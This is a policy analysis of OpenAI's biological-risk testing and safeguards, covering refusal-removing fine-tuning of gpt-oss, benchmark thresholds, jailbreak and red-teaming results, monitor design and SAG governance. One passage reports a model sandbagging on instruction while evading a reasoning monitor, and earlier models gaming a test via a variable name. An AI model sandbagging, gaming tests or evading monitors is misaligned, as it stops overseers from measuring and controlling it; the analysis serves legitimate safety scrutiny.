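*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. The assumed attacker had expertise in machine learning, could collect specialist data, and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. The team trained gpt-oss-120b with the same reinforcement learning methods used for OpenAI's own reasoning models, in which a model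 practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers.

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. OpenAI also trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology by teaching it to search the web and answer questions from public and internal biology datasets. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI made extra training material for that skill. It did not release the resulting models.

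This test was demanding by industry standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised it but added that OpenAI had once promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models and later dropped the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), quotes Adler and agrees that fine-tuning would be worth doing on closed models too. OpenAI's published tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 used helpful-only versions, so there is no public figure for how well either would do after the same fine-tuning.

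Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might still do better: their training sets were fairly small, their supporting software was simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, so an attacker with much less than a million dollars might achieve most of the improvement seen in OpenAI's worst case.

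The team also looked at whether reducing the biology in the training data had helped. OpenAI had roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. When neither model refused, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The reduction therefore had no clear effect, though it might have been the most durable safeguard, since fine-tuning cannot easily undo a gap in a model's knowledge.

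### The biology results

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts on the tests it had used for ChatGPT agent, and added TroubleshootingBench, the test of unpublished laboratory procedures that it also used for GPT-5.

| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above | Above |
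| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile PhD), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | Between the two |
| Errors in published protocols | 42% (median PhD), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th-percentile PhD) | Below | Not in the July tests |

The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version beat the experts.

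OpenAI's case for placing the model below High therefore depends heavily on the last two rows. They test whether a model can work out why an experiment went wrong, which is closer to what a novice in a laboratory would need than recalling facts. But TroubleshootingBench is small, and OpenAI based its threshold on 12 scientists who each answered 52 questions. If the questions are treated as independent, a score of 30% on 52 questions would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, which is wide enough to include the 36.4% threshold.

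gpt-oss was also compared with o3, a model below High. In OpenAI's own tests, Wallace and colleagues found that a fine-tuned, near-final version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. In the model card, which used the final version, o3 also scored higher on tacit knowledge.

The two models were closer in SecureBio's tests, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average across four automated benchmarks. OpenAI nevertheless reported in the model card that SecureBio had found it below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". That summary also covers longer design tasks and manual red-teaming, which may explain the difference. Or the comparison may have been too easy for gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3, which did worse than the normal o3 on one of these benchmarks in SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.

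The SAG reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's best methods. Unlike the group's findings on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, this conclusion was about the model alone and did not depend on any safeguards being sufficient.

### Whether other open models were already as good

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that the models would not, but did not attribute this conclusion to the SAG.

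At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open model. On SecureBio's benchmarks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about three to five points ahead of R1 with web browsing. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the testing. OpenAI tested them and judged them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. SecureBio had already finished its work, so it did not check that judgment.

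Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology. It was roughly level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1 on published protocols. On TroubleshootingBench, both it and the ordinary gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin. The comparison favoured gpt-oss because the team had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools, and doing so would probably narrow the gap. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for most of the tests but weakest for practical laboratory problems, which matter a great deal to a novice.

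Mowshowitz thought one of OpenAI's charts showed a potentially substantial jump. He accepted that a model that only matches an existing danger adds little to it, but he worried about every developer reasoning this way. Each can release a model only slightly better than the last, which raises the baseline for the next developer. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical without any single large step. In July, OpenAI had used this argument about small gains as a reason to treat ChatGPT agent as High.

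### The outside review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and spent an hour asking the researchers questions.

METR (2025) describes the scope of its work as intentionally narrow. Its recommendations had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences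 between the draft and the published paper.

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Among other things, it:

- added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures
- created TroubleshootingBench, because a model might have seen the published protocols in its training data
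- reported separately how often the model failed a question because it refused
- spelled out the skills and resources of the attacker it had in mind

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best answer. OpenAI had already tried this in part and expected it to add little. Another was to estimate how well someone could do by using an open model to answer whatever a closed model refused. OpenAI thought this would reveal little, because closed models rarely refused the harmless questions that made up most of its tests.

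The remaining recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA, the published-protocol test, to decide whether a model was High, because it imperfectly represents real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment, saying it gave a signal no other test did. According to METR, the decision mattered because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using, all but ProtocolQA. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have passed every test, since TroubleshootingBench did not yet exist.

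METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI first replied that it made these decisions through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Fixing a threshold in advance stops a company from changing it after seeing the scores, but outsiders who have never seen the threshold have to trust that the company kept to it.

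The tallies also don't quite match. METR's table adds up to eight recommendations carried out, but METR understood OpenAI to be claiming nine. And if METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, including six of the 12 urgent ones, that leaves five recommendations for the other reviewers, yet six urgent ones. The parties must have counted or labelled some of them differently.

This review came close to the independent expert opinion that the SAG may seek under the framework, since METR's recommendations went to the group as well as to OpenAI's researchers. It also improved the evidence in ways visible in the published results. But the reviewers gave their advice on testing before OpenAI had applied the final method to gpt-oss. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that anyone asked the reviewers whether the results showed that gpt-oss was below High, which the SAG had to decide.

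### Below High, in the same week as GPT-5

OpenAI's classifications are easiest to defend by comparing gpt-oss with o3. If o3 was below High, gpt-oss should be too, because it did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's tests even though OpenAI had worked harder to raise its scores. Treating ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High is consistent with this, because those decisions were precautionary.

Precaution also had much smaller downsides in those cases. Some biologists got vaguer answers from GPT-5 but could still use it. Treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it, and people would have gone without a cheap model that they could run privately and adapt to their own work. OpenAI pointed in particular to gpt-oss's nearly o3-level performance on health questions, which could be valuable where money is short or patients' data has to stay on site.

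However, o3 was not clearly below the High threshold, since OpenAI had described its earlier models as on the cusp of High. On all four tests that OpenAI gave to both the fine-tuned gpt-oss and ChatGPT agent, the two models scored on the same side of every human baseline. OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below High partly because of its ProtocolQA result, but ChatGPT agent also scored below the experts on that test, and OpenAI treated it as High. The agent was somewhat more capable, but the published scores alone do not explain why it needed OpenAI's strictest safeguards and gpt-oss did not.

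gpt-oss could pose more risk than o3 even if the two are equally capable. OpenAI could strengthen o3's safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can do neither with gpt-oss. This matters because, under the framework, OpenAI promises to reassess its tests as people find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If a reassessment showed that gpt-oss was more dangerous than expected, OpenAI could not act on the finding as it could with GPT-5.

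The finding can also carry over to later models. Under the framework, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. OpenAI has since built on gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models for classifying content.

According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High. Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release would make people safer on balance. These views are consistent, but releasing the model at those odds is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's caution over GPT-5, when it applied safeguards mainly to prepare for later models.

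The SAG's classification was defensible on the evidence, but the threshold was a poor test of whether to release the weights. OpenAI could have required the fine-tuned version of an open model to score clearly below any model it considered close to High. The 120b model might well have failed that test, because it matched o3 on SecureBio's benchmarks. The 20b model, which OpenAI did not put through the same fine-tuning, would have been more likely to pass.

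## Releases after GPT-5, up to GPT-6.2 Astra

After August 2025, OpenAI seldom had to justify its biology safeguards from scratch. Under the Preparedness Framework, a new release needs its own review only if no existing Safeguards Report covers its risks, and OpenAI expected most safeguards to carry over from model to model. It released more than a dozen models between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November 2026.

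Reusing an older model's safeguards is reasonable if the new model gives an attacker little more help than the old one did, and if the safeguards work about as well on the new model. OpenAI's capability tests can settle the first condition. The safeguards have to be tested separately on the new model, since a filter that worked on one model's answers may miss harmful content in another's.

### Carrying safeguards from model to model

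In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as the one for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In May 2026, OpenAI treated one of its fast "Instant" models, GPT-5.5 Instant, as High in biology for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI had already treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High, but the router sent most questions to a faster model.

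OpenAI reused safeguards most clearly for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it released on 22 September 2026 as cheaper alternatives to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reached the same capability determinations for them as for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, so it gave them the same safeguards. This spared the company some design work, but the SAG still made a recommendation based on a Safeguards Report, and OpenAI published a new statement that the safeguards were sufficient.

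The capability tests support this decision. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of OpenAI's four tests for Critical and worse on the other two. GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test, so OpenAI did not run the Critical tests on it.

There is less evidence that the safeguards worked equally well on the new models. OpenAI published new figures for how often Sol and Luna refuse dangerous requests, but none for how well the monitors performed on their answers. Some of the monitors introduced with GPT-5.6 read a model's internal activity and have to be trained separately for each model, so OpenAI could reuse their design but not the trained monitors themselves.

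OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and all four Critical tests, because earlier capability results would be especially unreliable for a model built for life-science research.

### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger configuration. Critics thought OpenAI was relying too heavily on one set of results. They objected that it had released its most capable system without publishing safety evaluations of it, and they could not tell whether it had run any privately. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a similar complaint about o3-pro. He argued that the point of a *system* card is that more than the model matters, and that a company should say so if it skips a full assessment.

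GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it uses extra computing power to work along several lines of reasoning at once. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the Pro setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

There is a good argument for this. Under the framework, OpenAI should already test a model at its highest settings and with the best supporting software. A model that stays safe when an attacker adds such software should also be safe when OpenAI adds it. An attacker could also approximate Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. This would be an imperfect imitation because OpenAI doesn't show customers the full reasoning behind each attempt.

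But the argument works only if OpenAI's tests draw out as much of the model's ability as Pro does. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each test question correctly. With two independent attempts and a perfect ability to recognize the right answer, it would score 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Real attempts tend to fail on the same questions, and models often choose badly between their own answers, so the gain would be smaller. A model just below a threshold might need only a few more points to cross it, though. OpenAI had declined to count the best of several attempts in every test of gpt-oss.

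OpenAI had been more careful with GPT-5. It generally relied on the results for gpt-5-thinking, but it measured the Pro version separately in biology. OpenAI said it did this because parallel computing can raise some scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold.

Those reasons are weaker once OpenAI treats the ordinary model as High, because a higher score would not change Pro's level unless it reached Critical. The critics therefore have a stronger case that OpenAI disclosed too little than that safeguards were missing. OpenAI could have answered most of their criticism with a paragraph in the GPT-5.4 card that either gave Pro's scores on the Critical tests or explained why it had not run them.

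### Whether the models had crossed the High threshold

OpenAI's High classifications in 2025 were precautionary. In 2026, it sometimes used firmer language:

| Release | Level in biology | OpenAI's statement about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Treated as High | OpenAI implemented "appropriate safeguards" |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Test results met the High threshold and fell below Critical | The SAG approved the safeguards plan as sufficient |
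| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High | OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model to "sufficiently minimize" the risks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Treated as High as a precaution, below Critical | The SAG made a recommendation and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Treated as High | As for GPT-6 Astra, with the GPT-5.6 safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Met the High threshold | OpenAI applied its "strongest safeguards yet" |

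GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology. OpenAI found it better than the ordinary model at useful biological work, so a firmer classification makes sense. The change in wording is harder to interpret for the general models. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI wrote in one place that the model "reaches" the High level and in another that it should "precautionarily be treated as High".

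OpenAI based the Astra decision partly on four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Because Astra refused many of the questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting refusals as correct answers. The table gives both scores for Astra, along with the scores for its smaller relatives:

| Test | High threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
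|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

METR had criticized OpenAI during the gpt-oss review for keeping its thresholds private, so publishing them was an improvement. Readers can now see that Astra passed three of the four tests by OpenAI's count, and that one of those three results depends on how OpenAI treated refusals.

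That test, on tacit knowledge, has 60 questions, and the threshold is 48 correct answers, or 80%. Astra got 38 right. Counting refusals as correct raised its score to 54, which implies 16 refusals. OpenAI's adjustment generously assumes that Astra knew the answer to every question it refused. But Astra got 86% of the other 44 questions right, and it needed to know only ten of the 16 refused answers to reach the threshold. OpenAI's conclusion therefore looks reasonable for this test, provided that the refused questions were not much harder than the rest.

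Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, scored below the threshold on ProtocolQA even with the adjustment. OpenAI had kept this test in 2025, more than a year earlier, against its reviewers' advice. OpenAI was also considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because it thought they might be too easy to remain useful, which would leave only ProtocolQA and one test that Astra passed.

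None of the four tests measures whether a novice can do the laboratory work. OpenAI acknowledged that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. The models have improved since the trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit, but success on written questions cannot show whether novices would now benefit in the laboratory.

OpenAI's wording for GPT-6.2 was stronger, but again the scores had not jumped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that both models "meet" the High threshold and notes that they did slightly worse on the High tests than before. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological ability.

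The models had nevertheless improved considerably since GPT-5. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% in August 2025, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8%, and an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. The two later scores exclude questions that the models refused, so the comparison is not exact, but GPT-5 rarely refused these questions. If GPT-5 was close to the High threshold, it is reasonable to think that later models had crossed it, although no single release proved this.

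### How near they came to Critical

OpenAI had used three tests of biological design to look for signs of the Critical level, at which a model could develop a new threat alone or help an expert do so. For GPT-6 Astra, it kept one, began retiring the other two and added three based on unpublished laboratory results, which a model could not find online.

| What the model predicts | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
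|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| The results of a virus–host laboratory screen | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| How bacterial viruses and DNA in their hosts evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

Where OpenAI had scores from both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions of Astra, the table shows the score closer to the threshold. No model crossed a threshold. The models came closest on the viral shell test, on which a simple open model scores 0.288. Astra's score was about three-quarters of the way from 0.288 to the threshold, as was GPT-5.6 Sol's. On the last test, Astra was further from the threshold than its predecessor, so the results do not show steady progress towards Critical.

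They also do not show a reliable margin of safety. OpenAI described the thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set those for the three new tests. The tasks are deliberately less dangerous than the abilities they represent. In the screen, for instance, the model predicts how existing viral proteins behave but does not design new ones. A model could fall short on all four tests and still help an expert in some other way, or pass one without being able to design a working threat.

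In a test that OpenAI has retired, Astra had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. It scored 0%, down from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so the score may reflect how Astra answered, for instance by naming several proteins or none. OpenAI said it retired the test because some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a variable in the test software.

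A more general worry is that a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous capabilities, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers, though the same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

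Astra did this on instruction, and OpenAI did not report any sandbagging on the biology tests. But OpenAI's case that Astra is below Critical depends on low scores, which sandbagging would also produce. Mowshowitz raised this concern about GPT-6.2, for which he found small net progress on the Critical tests. He doubted that the model was Critical in biology, but he was not confident.

OpenAI has begun to look for other evidence. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory tests:

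- Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an unpublished experiment is to support a given hypothesis
- EUREKA-Bench, in which it develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and graders score their accuracy and novelty separately
- a simulation by Sequitur Research of how much laboratory work the model can carry out unaided, using harmless organisms

These are closer to the abilities that define Critical, because designing something new takes ideas as well as predictions, and a model working alone would have to run a laboratory. Bio-Probe uses only 21 experimental results from seven academics, so it might detect only large differences between models.

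OpenAI was also preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology, as Astra already had in cybersecurity. It was developing four detailed scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. In September 2026, it was still considering options for such a model's safeguards. The framework requires these safeguards during development too, so OpenAI needs to choose them before it trains the model.

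### What replaced the 2025 monitors

GPT-6 Astra still has the two stages from 2025, a topical classifier followed by a reasoning monitor. The main addition is the activation classifier, which OpenAI first used with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. It looks at patterns in the model's internal activity as the model writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.

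This could help with two weaknesses of the 2025 system. An attacker who disguises the subject of a request may fool a classifier that reads only the text, but the model probably still has to represent the real subject internally to give a useful answer. Also, with GPT-5, some API users could receive part of a dangerous answer before the monitor finished checking it. OpenAI reserves the pausing system for higher-risk uses, but for all conversations the first stage now combines activation classifiers with an updated version of the older kind, and anything either one flags goes to the reasoning monitor.

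OpenAI also tried to stop the layers from failing together. It trained Astra's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that a prompt that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. Both still depend on OpenAI's taxonomy, and OpenAI did not report how often they failed on the same prompts. In 2025 it had scored the classifier and monitor on different material, but for Astra it measured them as one system, which is a better method. The reasoning monitor by itself performed about as well as it had with GPT-5.5.

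The larger improvement was in the model's own behaviour. The share of safe responses rose from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.0% for Astra on OpenAI's dual-use biology prompts, and from 94.3% to 99.8% on the most severe prompts. Astra was slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. OpenAI also trained Astra to have a stricter setting, which the company can switch on in risky situations to cover more dual-use requests.

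The difference was much greater on prompts that other AI models had written to defeat OpenAI's. The figures below are the share of these attacks that each model refused without help from any monitor:

| Model | High-risk biology | Severe biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% |

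OpenAI cautioned that its earlier models were bound to do badly because the attackers had aimed these prompts at them. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about one in 17 of the high-risk attacks, so its safety against this kind of attack depended almost entirely on the monitors and account enforcement.

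SecureBio's test of the safeguards was less favorable to Astra. Its BioTIER benchmark contains requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse and others that it thinks a model should answer. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the second, down from 99%. About one in six requests in the first group still got a substantive answer. Some of those answers may have been harmless, and OpenAI may disagree with SecureBio about which requests a model should refuse, but the result does not support a claim of near-perfect protection.

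For GPT-5, OpenAI had claimed that users could not cause severe harm by the routes in its threat model. It no longer claimed this for later releases. Instead, it wrote that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aimed to make them take an attacker considerable time and effort. The newer claim is easier to believe, but it relies more on catching people who keep trying.

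Enforcement had become more flexible by then. Besides suspending or banning an account, OpenAI could watch it more closely, apply stricter blocking, cut off advanced biology help or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. This gave reviewers intermediate options when they were unsure about a user. OpenAI also developed three detailed attack scenarios to test its safeguards, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, whereas its published map in 2025 had centred on a single respiratory virus.

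OpenAI used automated attackers on a large scale to look for jailbreaks. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the model under attack. Four private red-teaming organizations also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. But most of the specific results OpenAI published from this work concern cybersecurity, where testers can check whether an attack produced a working exploit. Nobody can safely check a biological answer that way, so a favourable result in cybersecurity is weak evidence of how much useful biology an attacker could get.

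### The bug bounty and trusted access

According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI launched a biology bug bounty for GPT-5.5 on the day it published the model's system card, with cash rewards for outside researchers who probed the model's biological safeguards. As with ChatGPT agent, the bounty began too late for its results to inform the decision to release the model. The results could still have informed later release decisions, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 within the next seven months. But when OpenAI described how it had tested Astra for jailbreaks, it cited its own automated searches and hired testers and did not mention bounty findings, so it is unclear what the bounty contributed to the safety case.

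OpenAI was still building its trusted access programme when it released GPT-5, and by September 2026 it was running one called Trusted Access for Biology Research. Organizations, not individuals, apply to join. OpenAI verifies each organization and reviews what it plans to do. Approved organizations can get dual-use answers that the ordinary product withholds, such as help with laboratory work on dangerous agents. OpenAI still monitors their use and withholds the most dangerous kinds of help.

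OpenAI had accepted the risk of such a programme in 2025 because it expected vetting to keep misuse rare. It could now test that expectation by reporting how many organizations had joined, how many it had turned away and whether any had lost access, but its description of the programme in the Astra card includes none of this information. The description also doesn't show whether the programme achieved its other purpose of sparing legitimate researchers from safeguards that refuse too many requests.

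At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It disclosed their participation to the government and planned to widen access later.

### A weakness found before GPT-6.2 Astra's release

Trusted access makes the model's own refusals more important, because OpenAI may relax the classifiers for vetted users. SecureBio found a serious problem with those refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested the model on requests for help getting around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the biology classifiers off, the model refused 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, but SecureBio warned that such help could still transfer to dangerous sequences.

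SecureBio received the model on 26 October 2026 and reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without classifiers refused every request in the benchmark. The versions with full safeguards had blocked all of these requests throughout, so an ordinary user would not have got an answer without also getting past the classifiers. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

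This is how pre-release testing ought to work, and it compares well with the release of GPT-5, when OpenAI was still patching a jailbreak on launch day. The testers who found the fault also tested the repair. But OpenAI made the repair within a week of the preliminary report, and a perfect score on the benchmark that exposed the problem does not show that the model would refuse similar requests in a different form.

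OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that it had adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests in response. Mowshowitz judged that this only partly made up for the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after the model whose refusals OpenAI had called its most robust, so each new model's refusals evidently needed their own tests.

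## What OpenAI's leadership did with the group's findings

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 after the SAG found their safeguards sufficient. No public account shows the company's leadership rejecting or amending any of the group's recommendations on biology, but OpenAI has described leadership's part in these decisions only briefly.

### What OpenAI put on record

In the 2025 system cards, OpenAI wrote that it had treated the models as High "in accord with the SAG recommendation" and that the group had found the safeguards sufficient. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, so Sam Altman or a designee presumably approved them both times. OpenAI did not say who made the decision or why. It reported no conditions from the group, though the group may have asked for changes that staff made before the cards came out.

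OpenAI was slightly more explicit in 2026. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI wrote that the internal Safeguards Report had informed both the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. This confirms that leadership reached its own conclusion, but the sentence covers biology and cybersecurity together and gives no reasons.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on its legal duties, now commits the company to recording, at least internally, why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification. It should address many attacks that the SAG's usual standard leaves out, because it covers risks of more than 50 deaths in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths.

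The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, which is the closest thing to a known disagreement between leadership and the SAG over biology. If leadership lowered the rating against the SAG's advice, that would be the most important fact in this history. But the SAG might have recommended the change, and OpenAI never recorded a lower rating in its public card. The clearest case of OpenAI changing the terms of a release is the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which the US government requested.

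### Who sat on the group

Sandhini Agarwal appears to be the only SAG member whose name is public. An OpenAI spokesperson identified her as the chair in April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article by a freelance journalist. She had worked at OpenAI for five years and led the group for two months. If she served the usual one-year term, she was chair when the SAG made its findings on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. That term would have ended around February 2026, and it is unclear who chaired the group when it considered the GPT-6 models.

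The spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. This suggests that she helped both set the requirements and judge whether OpenAI had met them. This arrangement should prevent late surprises, since staff can learn early what the group will want. It also makes the final judgment less independent, because a chair who approved a plan in advance may find it harder to conclude that it was inadequate.

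### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make its first recommendations. Altman was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024), and several of the company's safety and research managers were also members. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Altman had left and Zico Kolter had become chair, so the committee was better placed to question management.

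There is some evidence that the board committee looked at the biology safeguards before the first High release. In *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*, Werner (2025) summarizes OpenAI's June 2025 post on the subject and writes that the committee had "reviewed and implemented" the measures in models such as GPT-4o. That wording is probably garbled, because a board committee would not normally build safeguards and OpenAI had added its early biology safeguards to o3. It most likely means that the committee had reviewed the company's general approach.

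Such a review would have been useful, but it could not have covered the final Safeguards Report for ChatGPT agent because OpenAI was still testing the agent. There is no public sign that the committee reviewed that report or GPT-5's before launch, or that it has ever stopped or delayed a release over biology.

The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, after both launches, when OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its new corporate structure. Fortune reported that OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Kolter would not join the for-profit company's board, but could attend all its meetings and see the information it received about AI safety decisions. This should make it harder for management to keep an unfavourable SAG finding from him. For OpenAI's European releases, the board of OpenAI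 Ireland Limited also oversees these risks for the purposes of EU law.

In September 2026, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that Paul Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as only a non-voting observer at the company. He is a full member of the foundation's board and of the Safety and Security Committee.

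Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. The foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. His appointment gives the committee a member who could read a Safeguards Report critically, though his main expertise is in alignment rather than biology. It also reduces outside scrutiny. He still advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests OpenAI's models, but will now recuse himself from all of its model evaluations.

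### Why agreement proves little

The favourable explanation for the record is that a well-run process should usually end in agreement. OpenAI had already tried early versions of its biology safeguards on o3, so by July 2025 the group was reviewing a system that staff had designed to meet its standard. Members could raise any objections while there was still time to fix the problem, and leadership would then receive a recommendation it had no reason to reject.

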